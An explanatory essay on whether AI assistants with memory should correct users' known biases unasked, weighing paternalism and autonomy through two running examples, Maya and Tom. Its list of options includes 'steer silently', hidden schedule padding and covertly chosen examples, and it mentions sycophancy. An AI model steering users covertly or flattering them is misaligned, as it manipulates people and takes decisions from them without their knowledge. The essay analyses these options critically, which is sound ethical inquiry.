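# Personalized debiasing assistants: should an AI argue against a user's known biases?

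## What a personalized debiasing assistant would do, and what paternalism means

A personalized debiasing assistant is an AI system that keeps a record of its user, uses it to identify where her judgment tends to go wrong, and tries to correct her. Debiasing means any attempt to reduce the effect of a bias on a person's judgment, and psychologists were trying it with training and checklists long before chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, so an assistant could in principle challenge her recurring errors as well as what she said in her latest message.

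People disagree about whether an AI assistant should argue against a user's known biases. Some think it should correct a bias it knows about without being asked. Others object that this fails to respect the user's autonomy, meaning her right to run her own thinking. A third group would allow it only if she agreed beforehand. A fourth view is that the assistant should give everyone accurate answers without targeting anyone. Part of the disagreement is empirical and concerns whether such corrections work. The rest is about paternalism, which roughly means acting on people without their consent for their own good.

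### How an assistant comes to know its user

An assistant's user model is what it has stored or inferred about a particular user. Some of it comes from things she tells the assistant to keep, some from her past conversations, and some from inference, for example from the way she writes. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, distinguish explicit signals, such as a stated preference or a rating, from implicit ones inferred from conversational cues. They also express personalization as a change to a formula. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the text before it, written as p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). Personalization adds a term for the user, giving p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is whatever the system has on user i. The simplest way to supply Uᵢ is to paste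 a profile of her into the prompt. The formula doesn't specify what the profile is for. The same note about a user can make the answer more critical or more sycophantic, which means telling her what she wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, mostly saved information when users gave a cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through users' past chats and written an account of them without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a stronger version in June 2026, lists "implicit preferences" among the things the new version should pick up. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include the user's past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

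Gemini can draw on more data if the user links her accounts, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, according to Google. In November 2026 Google began to show users a summary of what Gemini has gathered about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and that the user can edit them. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) adds that the details can include her health. Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones, according to Microsoft. Claude saves notes by topic during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the notes usually cover the user's role and projects, the people in her life, and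 how she likes to work and communicate.

These are facts about a user and her preferences. A record of how well she judges would take more work to assemble. Take Maya, whose last twelve projects took on average 1.5 times as long as she had estimated. To learn this, her assistant must record each estimate when she makes it, notice when the project ends, perhaps months later, and match the two. Current memory systems make this harder because they are designed to stay up to date. If Maya mentions to Claude that a deadline has moved, her next conversation starts from the new deadline. ChatGPT's background process turns a planned trip into a past one. Most users want this, but the assistant needs Maya's old dates to measure her error. Her earlier chats usually remain in her history, so software could be built to go back and match her estimates with the outcomes.

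Tom believes that NASA staged the moon landing and once told his assistant so. Today he asks it an unrelated question about space travel. Whether the assistant still has the earlier remark depends on the product. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs and politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* also uses the looser phrase "health or beliefs", and it isn't obvious whether that covers Tom's view of the moon landing. Users can turn on storage of these topics, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves something about one. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if they share it.

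A user may also be unable to see what an assistant has concluded about her. ChatGPT shows a memory summary, but OpenAI states that it can omit details, including some that are "unsuitable for the summary". The conclusions can also be wrong. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a man with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might assume that he loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, writes more generally that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant." The mistake about golf leaves the man with some poor gift ideas. A similar mistake about Maya, whose projects may run late because her clients keep changing the brief, would lead the assistant to correct a fault she does not have.

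### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction, so a single mistake is not a bias, however large. If Maya had no bias, the ratio of actual to estimated time would scatter around 1, with some projects early and others late. Her average of 1.5 suggests a bias but does not prove one. A good estimator who finished eleven projects exactly on time and took seven times as long as planned on a twelfth would have the same average (18 divided by 12). The assistant therefore needs the spread of the ratios as well as their mean. The discussion below assumes that Maya's overruns are spread across most of her twelve projects.

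Her tendency is called the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran over. Two other biases will come up often. Overconfidence is being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Someone who claims to be 90 percent sure of each of a hundred answers, but gets seventy right, is overconfident. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that favors what one already believes, and to trust it too readily. Tom would show it if he searched for oddities in the Apollo photographs but never for explanations of them.

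An assistant can check for the planning fallacy by comparing a user's estimate with the date the project ends, and for overconfidence by comparing how sure she was of her answers with how many were right. Confirmation bias affects how a person searches for information, so there is seldom an outcome to compare it with, but that search now often happens in a chat with the assistant. Lim (2025), in *DeBiasMe*, a position paper on teaching university students to use AI, describes how confirmation bias can shape how a student words a prompt, so that the reply reinforces what she already thought.

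An unusual value or a minority opinion can also look like bias in a user model. Maya may know that six weeks is optimistic but prefer missing a tight target to meeting a loose one, in which case her "estimate" was a goal rather than a forecast. Similarly, the number of people who share a belief does not settle whether it is true, let alone whether a bias produced it. Alfred Wegener was in the minority in 1912 when he argued, correctly, that the continents move.

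Tom's case is harder to classify than Maya's. His belief is false, so the assistant has certainly recorded an error. To call that error a bias, the assistant would have to infer a wider tendency, such as a readiness to explain public events by secret plots, and one belief about one event is weak evidence for that.

### Five things the assistant could do

Suppose Maya asks for help scheduling a new project, which she expects to take six weeks. Tom asks how long a crewed flight to Mars would take. Neither has asked for correction or agreed to it in advance. The assistant could do any of the following, from least to most intrusive.

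1. Answer accurately. Maya gets a competent six-week schedule. Tom learns that the flight would take roughly six to nine months each way.
2. Mention the tendency. The assistant adds one sentence: Maya's last twelve projects ran about half as long again as she had estimated, or Tom has said before that he doubts the moon landing, which may color how he reads NASA's figures.
3. Offer a counterargument. Maya reads that nine weeks is likelier than six, and which stages usually overrun. Tom reads, below his answer about Mars, that observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors the Apollo crews left behind. The assistant then drops the matter.
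4. Argue at length to change her mind. It takes up each reply and keeps going. With Tom this would be a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which an AI answers a person's stated reasons for a false belief with counterevidence.
5. Steer silently. Maya receives a schedule with hidden padding in every stage. Tom's answer draws its examples from the Apollo flights, chosen to wear down his doubt, and he hears nothing of the purpose.

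The second, third and fourth actions are unsolicited corrections if the user did not ask for them or agree to them beforehand. The fifth is hidden steering. It takes less of the user's time than a long argument and may annoy her less, but it comes last because she cannot refuse or answer steering she does not notice.

The line between the first action and the second depends on what the user asks. If Maya had asked whether six weeks was realistic, an accurate answer would have had to use her record, and it would clearly have been solicited. Tom's question about Mars gives the assistant no similar reason to use what it knows about him.

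### Paternalism and epistemic paternalism

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three conditions hold: Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X acts without Y's consent, and X does so only because X believes Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Dworkin prefers a definition free of moral judgment, if one is adequate, so calling an act paternalistic in this sense doesn't imply that it is wrong.

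Epistemic paternalism aims at what a person believes or how she reasons. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) gives it three conditions too: someone interferes with another person's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, does so without consulting her, and does so for her epistemic good, that is, to give her truer beliefs or better reasoning. In the standard example, a judge keeps a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight.

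Applied to the five actions, with no request and no prior agreement, the two definitions come out like this:

| Action | Paternalism (Dworkin) | Epistemic paternalism (Ahlstrom-Vij) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Answer accurately | No. It gives the user what she asked for. | No. It serves the inquiry she began. |
| 2. Mention the tendency | Probably not. She gains a fact and loses no option. | Probably not for Maya; arguable for Tom, who was inquiring into something else. |
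| 3. Offer a counterargument | Arguable. She can reject the reasons, but she had not put the matter up for discussion. | Arguable, and more so for Tom. |
| 4. Argue at length | Yes, if she must sit through the argument to get her schedule; otherwise arguable. | Likely. The assistant has taken over the direction of her inquiry. |
| 5. Steer silently | Yes, if the aim is her good. | Yes, if the aim is her epistemic good. |

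Most of the doubtful entries depend on what counts as interference. If only limits on action counted, almost nothing a chat assistant said would be paternalistic, because it cannot lock a door or confiscate anything. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider first condition, which also covers interfering with a person's decision-making. Hidden padding in a schedule clearly does that. An honest counterargument is harder to classify because it works through the user's own judgment, and giving someone reasons is usually seen as the model way to influence her without interfering. Anyone who still counts it as interference has to explain why an unrequested argument from a colleague is different, or accept that the colleague is interfering too.

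The second conditions of the two definitions differ more than they seem to. Suppose the assistant asks Tom whether he would like to hear the case against his view, he says no, and it makes the case anyway. It has acted without his consent, which meets Dworkin's condition. But because it consulted him, on a literal reading it doesn't meet Ahlstrom-Vij's, even though it ignored his answer.

Dworkin's third condition concerns X's motive. A chatbot may have no motives in the relevant sense, so the natural candidate for X is the company that trained it. A company that has its assistant rebut moon-landing denial may care about both Tom's beliefs and its own reputation, and the word "only" in the condition would then exclude the act. That seems more like an accident of wording than a good reason to say the act isn't paternalistic. A company that steered Tom purely for its own benefit would be doing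 something worse than paternalism, though it would fall outside both definitions.

The two users would also benefit in different ways. Maya presumably wants to finish on time, so a better estimate would help her carry out a plan she already has. London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that a system assists people when it enables them to better advance the plans and projects that matter to them, and that help without this connection can become unjustified paternalism. Tom apparently wanted to find out about Mars. His belief about 1969 probably does him little harm, and the benefit of correcting it would be almost wholly epistemic. This makes his case a purer test of epistemic paternalism than Maya's, which better tests the ordinary kind.

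Behavioral science distinguishes nudges from boosts, and this distinction does not match the divisions in the list. A nudge steers a choice by changing how options or information are presented, without removing any option. A scheduling form that defaults to nine weeks but lets Maya change it to six is a nudge. If the assistant explains why it chose nine, it has also mentioned her tendency; if it hides the reason, it is steering her silently. A boost builds a person's own ability to judge, which she can then use or ignore. For example, the assistant could teach Maya to look up her last few comparable projects before she names a date.

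Lim's prototype, also called DeBiasMe, is close to a boost. Before a student sends a prompt to an AI system, the tool highlights possible biases in the wording and suggests alternatives, and the student decides what to change. It works from the prompt's text and doesn't need a history of the student. Lim tested an earlier version with usability checks, think-aloud sessions and expert reviews. These methods can show whether students understand the flags, but not whether their judgment improves afterwards.

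## The case for correcting a user's known biases unasked

The case for unasked correction starts with a courtroom practice, in which judges keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury. American judges can exclude even relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the debate about such practices in 1991 with "Epistemic Paternalism". In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* (2013), Pritchard still called it the only substantive discussion of the subject in epistemology.

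Courts deliberately withhold some relevant evidence from jurors, and few people object, because they expect better verdicts from jurors who know less. This practice breaks a rule that Goldman considered and that sounds natural, which is that whoever controls the evidence on a question should share all of it that is relevant and easy to share. Goldman argued that jurors, scientists and sometimes others benefit from protection against their own "folly" (quoted in Bernal and Axtell 2020, *Epistemic Paternalism*). He added that a lot depends on how much power the controlling agent has, how far its control reaches and what rights citizens hold.

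The courtroom is an easy case for the defenders. Bullock points out in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that a wrong verdict mainly harms the defendant or the public, so the court has reasons to withhold evidence besides the jurors' own good. Jurors also arguably accept such rules when they accept the role. Tom hasn't accepted such a role, and his being wrong about the moon landing doesn't put anyone at risk of prison. To extend the argument from juries to Tom and Maya, defenders have to show that ordinary people need the same sort of help in their everyday inquiries and won't arrange it for themselves.

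### Why people would not correct themselves

Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) argues for correcting people's biases unasked. He starts from human fallibility and "a strong and stubborn tendency to overestimate our reasoning capacities." The argument can be set out in the following steps.

1. People are prone to bias, so many of their beliefs are less accurate than they could be.
2. Some remedies would help, such as intellectual advice and reasoning aids.
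3. Because people overestimate their own reasoning, each of them sees why others should use the remedies but "will tend not to see the point" of using them herself.
4. If the remedies are optional, many people who need them will therefore leave them unused.
5. So if people are to reason more accurately, someone must sometimes interfere with their inquiries without asking them first.

*Paternalism and Cognitive Bias* (Trout, 2005) reports that hiring officers and parole boards who hold unstructured interviews predict less accurately than simple statistical rules that ignore the interviews. The interviews make their predictions worse. Trout writes that even people who know this keep trusting their impressions, because each believes that this time is an exception.

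Step 3 is the crucial step. If Maya would gladly accept a reminder about her overruns, her assistant could just ask whether she wants one, and there would be no case for reminding her without asking.

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less susceptible to a number of biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or their fellow travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves above average on various traits read that most people inflate such ratings. When asked about their own ratings, about 63 percent insisted they had been accurate, and another 13 percent thought they had been too modest. In the last study, participants judged a test by how well they had scored on it. They called this biased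 in another participant but saw no bias in their own judgment.

Later work found the same pattern with other biases and other people. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested for blind spots about classic errors of judgment such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. People with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 600 US residents. Over 85 percent thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person thought they were more biased. At most half of a group can be less biased than its median member, so although most of the 85 percent may have been right, many must have been wrong.

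People's tendency to underrate their own bias seems well established. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument also requires that they reject remedies because of it, and the evidence for that is thinner. The most direct support comes from Scopelliti and colleagues, who found that people with larger blind spots took less account of advice and gained less from training against a different bias. But Pronin's participants had read only a general description of how people inflate their ratings. Maya's assistant could show her the dates of twelve of her own projects, which are harder to dismiss. However, West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so persuading Maya that she is optimistic about deadlines may not be enough unless she also changes how she makes estimates.

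### Conditions for justified interference

Ahlstrom-Vij does not think that bias alone justifies interfering. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, describes two conditions that Ahlstrom-Vij considers jointly sufficient. The burden-of-proof condition requires anyone who wants to interfere to show, from the available evidence, that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit" from the interference, compared with the relevant alternatives. The alignment condition requires that reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as money or health, either support the interference or be neutral.

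Maya's twelve past projects are good evidence that she has the bias, but not that she will benefit if her assistant mentions her overruns unasked. To test that, the company behind the assistant would need to compare users who were told about their overruns with similar users who were not, and also with users whom the assistant first asked for permission, since asking is an obvious alternative and takes almost no effort. The word "everyone" makes the standard even harder to meet, because a policy that improved most people's estimates but worsened a few people's would not clearly meet it.

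Croce thinks this condition suits large-scale policies better than dealings with one person. A teacher who withholds the solution to a geometry problem so that a student develops her own analytical skill has no statistics on whether this works, but may have good reason to think that this student will benefit. Croce therefore requires only robust reasons to believe that the particular person will benefit. Maya's assistant might acquire such reasons. If it had mentioned her record before two earlier projects and her estimates had then been more accurate, that would be some evidence that the reminders help her, though two projects is very few.

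The alignment condition looks easier to satisfy. A realistic date would spare Maya late nights and awkward calls to clients. But if a tight target also makes her work faster, she has a practical reason to be left alone. Taken literally, the condition fails if there is any practical reason against correcting her, however weak. Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that strong epistemic reasons may sometimes outweigh a weak practical one, so a correction that fails the condition can still be justified. In such a case, his two conditions don't settle whether to correct her, and someone has to weigh the reasons against each other.

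Bullock doubts that accuracy always does more good than harm. Some researchers link an inflated view of oneself with protection against depression and with greater success, so a correction could leave a person better informed but worse off. If truer beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives, she argues, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, which would sometimes recommend leaving a bias in place or even encouraging it. The alternative is that truer beliefs justify interference regardless of how the person's life goes, which Bullock finds implausible. A defender can accept the first view in Maya's case, because better estimates serve her work. Tom's case is harder to defend because he would gain little beyond a truer belief.

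### Correction as help with a person's own aims

Trout, writing about government and other institutions, tries to avoid this difficulty by tying correction to what the person already wants. He argues that some biases persist "even when there are no limits on the evidence" available to the person deciding. In an experiment he cites, people judged which cause of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99 percent of the time, but they were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time.

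Maya's bias is also one of his examples. He describes academics who agree to write one article after another, each of which looks manageable, and are then surprised to be swamped. Following Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described the planning fallacy, he says this happens because people think through the parts of the task at hand and neglect how similar tasks turned out. Adding some slack to the estimate seldom helps, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. The academic should instead count how many articles she finished over the last five years or so, ask whether the new one is unusual, and predict from there, although people can always find a special reason why the record doesn't apply this time.

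Trout holds that an intervention is warranted if the person would have chosen differently had she been fully informed and unbiased. He doesn't regard this as paternalism. "Debiasing promotes rather than undermines autonomy", he writes, because the biases frustrate plans that people made on reflection. Maya wants to finish on time. If she would drop the six-week estimate after properly considering her record, an assistant that brings up the record is helping her do what she set out to do. The same reasoning applies to Tom only if being right about the moon landing is one of his aims. It might be, since people who doubt official accounts often say that they care about the truth.

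Whether Trout escapes the charge of paternalism depends partly on the definition. The one he uses requires interference against a person's will. Dworkin's later wording requires only that the person has not consented, and Maya has not consented just because she would have agreed if fully informed. Trout's most impressive example, the US retirement plan Save More Tomorrow, doesn't show that such hypothetical agreement is enough, because employees chose to enroll and could leave whenever they liked. They committed part of their future raises to savings, and inertia, which normally stops people from saving, then kept them in the plan. Savings rates rose from 3.5 to 11.6 percent of pay over 28 months.

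Trout's example of road markings is a closer match for unasked correction. Chevrons painted on the road make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, so they slow down. Crashes at six locations in Japan with these markings fell by 40 percent. Trout admits that the drivers "are, in effect, being tricked," but asks why a reasonable person would reject the trick when she loses nothing by it and is safer. The autonomy objection to unsolicited correction is largely an attempt to answer this question.

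### Sunstein's choice engines

Trout had institutions in mind, and an institution mostly has to treat everyone alike. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, argues that AI could remove this limitation. He notes that calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. Because an intervention can improve average behavior while making some people worse off, he sees reason to target help at those who need it.

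A proposed tool called a "choice engine" would use information about a person to recommend what she should choose. It could make up for what she doesn't know and for behavioral biases, especially present bias, the tendency to give today's costs and benefits too much weight. For example, a buyer might pass over a car that costs $800 more now but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A choice engine could put that car at the top of a list ranked good, better and best, explain the ranking, and let the buyer see other options.

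Sunstein distinguishes degrees of paternalism in such tools. An engine that only provides a menu of suitable options need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in front of poor choices, for example by asking "are you sure you want to?" or requiring several clicks. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every option except the one it judges best, or makes the others extremely hard to reach. Because people care about different things, he insists on a high degree of freedom of choice. He also calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation, and warns that an engine could have its own biases or serve a self-interested company.

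A choice engine might rank a nine-week schedule above a six-week one for Maya and leave both available. This is a modest intervention, and she did ask for a schedule. In Sunstein's car example, the buyer also asks the engine about cars. Sunstein's proposal therefore best supports correcting biases within a task the user has brought to the assistant, and gives much less support to raising Apollo with a man who asked about Mars. His retirement example goes further, because an employer may enroll workers in the plan that seems best for each of them before they ask for anything, although they can still opt out.

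### Arguing with a person or arranging her information

In most of these examples, someone changes what information a person gets or how it is presented, without arguing with them. The judge withholds a fact, and the highway department paints the road. The same reasoning may not apply to an assistant that goes through Tom's replies one by one.

Bullock's account of interference allows for correcting a user's biases unasked. She counts disclosing unwanted information, as well as withholding information, as interfering with someone's inquiry, so a defender of epistemic paternalism can defend telling people things as well as keeping things from them. But telling people may not work. Trout calls mental exercises such as considering the opposite "inside" strategies, and changes to a person's surroundings "outside" strategies. He expects little of inside strategies because they require conditions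 that seldom hold together: the person must want to be accurate, know that something may be distorting her judgment, and know in which direction and by how much.

An assistant with a good user model could tell Maya the direction and size of her error, which few people know about themselves and which Trout, writing in 2005, had no reason to expect anyone to supply. She would still have to care about accuracy and make the effort. Trout also cites an experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff in which people became less overconfident when they produced reasons against their own answers. Telling people to think harder had no effect. An assistant might therefore do better to ask Maya what could delay this project than to tell her to be careful, though asking her to produce the reasons is different from giving her a list.

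A deeper problem is that the argument may also justify steering people silently, as the chevrons do. If people are so sure of their own reasoning that they refuse help, they will presumably discount an argument against them too. Ahlstrom-Vij's later paper *Esoteric Reliabilism* adds to this worry by citing evidence that people who are committed to forming beliefs reliably become overconfident and second-guess rules of thumb that work. Telling Maya about a better method might lead her to tinker with it.

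In response, Trout recommends using the least restrictive of the methods that work comparably well and, ideally, keeping the reasons for an intervention accessible to the person. He weakens this elsewhere by advising that, once people have identified the most reliable strategy, we should avoid drawing their attention to the option of abandoning it. Still, some ways of presenting information hide nothing. Suppose 1,000 women go for routine breast screening. Ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive, as do 99 of the 990 without cancer. Of the 107 women who test positive, then, eight have cancer, or about 7 percent. When Gerd Gigerenzer gave people such counts, 46 percent found the right answer, compared with 16 percent of those given the same facts as probabilities. An assistant could similarly tell Maya how many of her last twelve projects ran over and show her the arithmetic.

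Another advantage of openly adding a counterargument, rather than withholding a fact, is that Maya keeps all the information she had. A 2025 article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* argues that a fact withheld to prevent one mistake may be just what a person needed to get something else right, and that an outsider rarely knows enough about her other evidence to foresee this. An assistant that remembers its user knows more of that evidence than a judge knows of a juror's, but far from all of it.

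### The designers' own blind spot

The people who build a debiasing assistant are subject to the same biases as its users. Trout notes that physicists, economists and demographers have been overconfident in their own fields, and West, Meserve and Stanovich give no reason to think that clever engineers have smaller blind spots. A team that is sure its assistant can tell bias from an unusual opinion may itself be overconfident.

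Defenders can fairly reply that people see bias in others more easily than in themselves, so this blind spot is a reason to let someone else do the checking. The burden-of-proof condition also requires designers to produce evidence that the correction works, rather than rely on their own confidence. This requirement helps most where outcomes show whether the correction worked. If users like Maya keep missing their deadlines by the same margin after the assistant intervenes, designers who check the results will find out that they were wrong.

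Goldman also required grounds for considering the interfering agent an expert. Croce replies that expertise in a subject is the wrong qualification, because intervening in another person's thinking is a different task from an expert's and requires different intellectual virtues. For example, an assistant that knows a great deal about the Apollo program can still know very little about why Tom doubts it.

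## The autonomy objection to unsolicited correction

The usual answer to Trout's question about the painted chevrons is that a driver's own good is hers to pursue, and that others can wrong her by taking over the job even if they do it well. But people who appeal to autonomy may be objecting to different things. *Paternalism as Punishment* separates the view that paternalism is wrong because it interferes with a person's autonomy from the view that it is wrong because of the paternalist's motive. Critics can make at least four arguments against a debiasing assistant, and a design that avoids one may still face another.

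### Whose decision it is

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not compel an adult for her own good, partly because even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A good user model weakens that reason. For example, Maya's assistant may have a record of the dates of twelve projects she has half forgotten.

According to the account of paternalism that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave in 2000, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own is better. This account does not depend on who knows more. It also does not require them to act for the other person's good, so a company with mixed motives, which falls outside Dworkin's definition, can still be paternalistic.

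1. Some matters are a person's own to settle, such as how she schedules her work and which subjects she looks into.
2. Someone who acts on his own view of such a matter, because he thinks it better than hers, puts his judgment in place of hers.
3. That wrongs her unless she has agreed to it, even if his view is correct.
4. An assistant that corrects a known bias unasked does the same.
5. So unasked correction wrongs the user.

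Defenders dispute the fourth premise because giving someone a reason leaves the decision with her. Mill similarly wrote that considerations to aid a man's judgment "may be offered to him, even obtruded on him, by others", provided that he remains the final judge. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill allows remonstrating, reasoning, persuading and entreating but rules out compulsion and control. Cholbi takes these remarks to suggest that paternalism is essentially influence by less than fully rational means. By that standard, the assistant may tell Maya that nine weeks is more likely than six, since she can still choose six, but it may not secretly pad every stage, because it would then be deciding the length of the project while Maya believed she had decided it.

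Some substitutions are worse than others. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Tina wants to stop Ursula from enrolling at Middling. Ursula has more reason to resent Tina for making Middling look unattractive than for making it harder to enroll, and the most reason if Tina keeps her from taking Middling seriously at all. An assistant that never let Maya see a six-week plan as a real possibility would be interfering in this last way.

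Tom's case is different because whether the moon landing happened isn't up to him, whereas a deadline is up to Maya. But he can decide whether to spend his evening on the subject, so the objection in his case is to the assistant's choice of topic. It gets stronger as the argument gets longer. Tom loses little time to a short paragraph below his answer about Mars, but much more if he has to sit through a debate before he learns the flight time.

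### Good reasons offered out of distrust

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, challenges the defenders' assumption that offering reasons is always respectful. He argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on her own affairs. *Paternalistic persuasion*, a paper about doctors and patients, describes the intrusion as obstructing the other person's ability to reason independently. Someone who hears the answer before she has had time to look for it loses the chance to find it herself.

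Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) explains why paternalism would be wrong. *Paternalism at a Distance* distinguishes two versions of his explanation. In the first, people who act as if they have better judgment than another adult deny that she is their equal. In the second, which involves no comparison, treating an adult as if she could not rationally pursue her own good diminishes her moral status.

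1. Others should presume that a competent adult can weigh the reasons that bear on her own affairs.
2. Someone who gives her reasons because he doubts this, and lets the doubt show, treats her as less than competent.
3. A debiasing assistant gives its reasons because its record indicates that she weighs evidence badly.
4. So its corrections demean her, even when they are true.

Quong's own definition partly answers the objection. It concerns doubts about how well a person would decide if she had the relevant information, so giving her information she lacks expresses no such doubt. Maya has probably never worked out how far her projects overrun on average, and the assistant can tell her without insulting her. This defense is weaker if she already half knows it, as people prone to the planning fallacy often do, and by the fifth reminder the assistant is telling her nothing new.

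Critics of Quong also point out that a well-founded judgment about someone's abilities can hardly be wrong just because it is unflattering. This reply works better for a judgment about Maya's estimates, which is based on her record, than for one about how Tom weighs evidence.

Friends and doctors often offer unwelcome reasons, and people seldom feel wronged. *Paternalistic persuasion* regards persuasion as generally paternalistic but exempts what it calls convincing, in which the doctor offers arguments without manipulation and appeals to the patient's own reasoning. The comparison only partly supports unsolicited correction by an assistant, because a patient has come to the doctor about her health, and a friend who teases Maya about deadlines can expect some teasing back. Neither justification applies when an assistant answers Tom's question about Mars by bringing up Apollo, though his prior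 consent would provide one.

Saying nothing can also be disrespectful. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley argues that people have a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) not to give up on persuading someone because they distrust her capacity to engage with moral reasons. Giving up for that reason is itself paternalistic. Galley is writing about moral questions, but the point also applies to Tom. A company would insult him by telling its assistant to avoid Apollo because people like him are beyond argument, but there is no insult in an assistant leaving Apollo alone because he asked about Mars.

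Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can wrong her, but thinks it does so when it is against her will. This version applies better to a chatbot because it doesn't depend on whether software can distrust anyone. It clearly counts against correcting Tom if he has said he doesn't want to discuss the subject, but it is less useful for judging the case of a user who has never been asked. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, which may be why Tom seems to have a stronger complaint than Maya.

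### Reasoning with a person and managing her

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes people take toward one another. People argue, take offense and feel grateful when they take the participant attitude, while those who take the objective attitude see someone as a case to handle, treat or train. If your attitude to a person is wholly objective, Strawson wrote, "You can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him."

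Strawson was writing about people, but a critic can extend the contrast to a system that predicts its user's errors. The critic must assume that respecting a person as a reasoner requires being open to correction by her. They must also assume that a system built to predict her errors and choose the words most likely to prevent them is not open to her correction, because it treats her answers as more data about her. If both assumptions are true, the assistant only appears to reason with her.

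Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* raises a related worry about arguments between people. He assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends, and also take those beliefs as evidence that they reason well. Anyone who wants to change such a belief has three options. Suppose Tom and his oldest friends all doubt the moon landing, and an assistant tries to correct him. It could ignore what the belief does for him, which is insensitive. It could tell him that he believes it because of his friends, which is uncivil. Or it could work around the friendships without mentioning them, perhaps by quoting only people his friends admire, which is manipulative. An assistant that remembers Tom's friends can more easily do the second and third.

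Marshall favors persuasion on the whole. He thinks even a justified attempt can leave the persuader with something to make up for, but that fully informed consent would plausibly remove the disrespect. He also accepts that how many beliefs people hold in this way is an empirical question. Tom, for example, may believe what he does simply because he watched a convincing video.

The best reply to the Strawsonian argument is that the two attitudes can be combined. Strawson himself discussed the psychoanalyst, who suspends some ordinary attitudes to a patient in order to make the suspension unnecessary. A teacher who can predict her pupils' mistakes can still listen to what they say. Whether this reply works for an assistant depends largely on how it treats the user's answers. If Maya says that her clients kept changing the brief, and the assistant revises its note about her, her reasons have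 counted. If it treats every such answer as "rationalization", the objection stands, however polite the assistant is.

Neil Levy goes further and denies that steering people and reasoning with them are opposites. Critics commonly say that nudging bypasses reasoning. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, frames the worry as whether nudging undermines a person's ability to reason well. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons, even if the person doesn't notice. For example, if Maya's scheduling form defaults to nine weeks, she may treat the default as a recommendation based on her records, which gives her a reason to accept it.

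Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends "nudges to reason", which change minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a source that the audience won't dismiss out of hand. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that these nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that Keeling had shown at most that the nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances.

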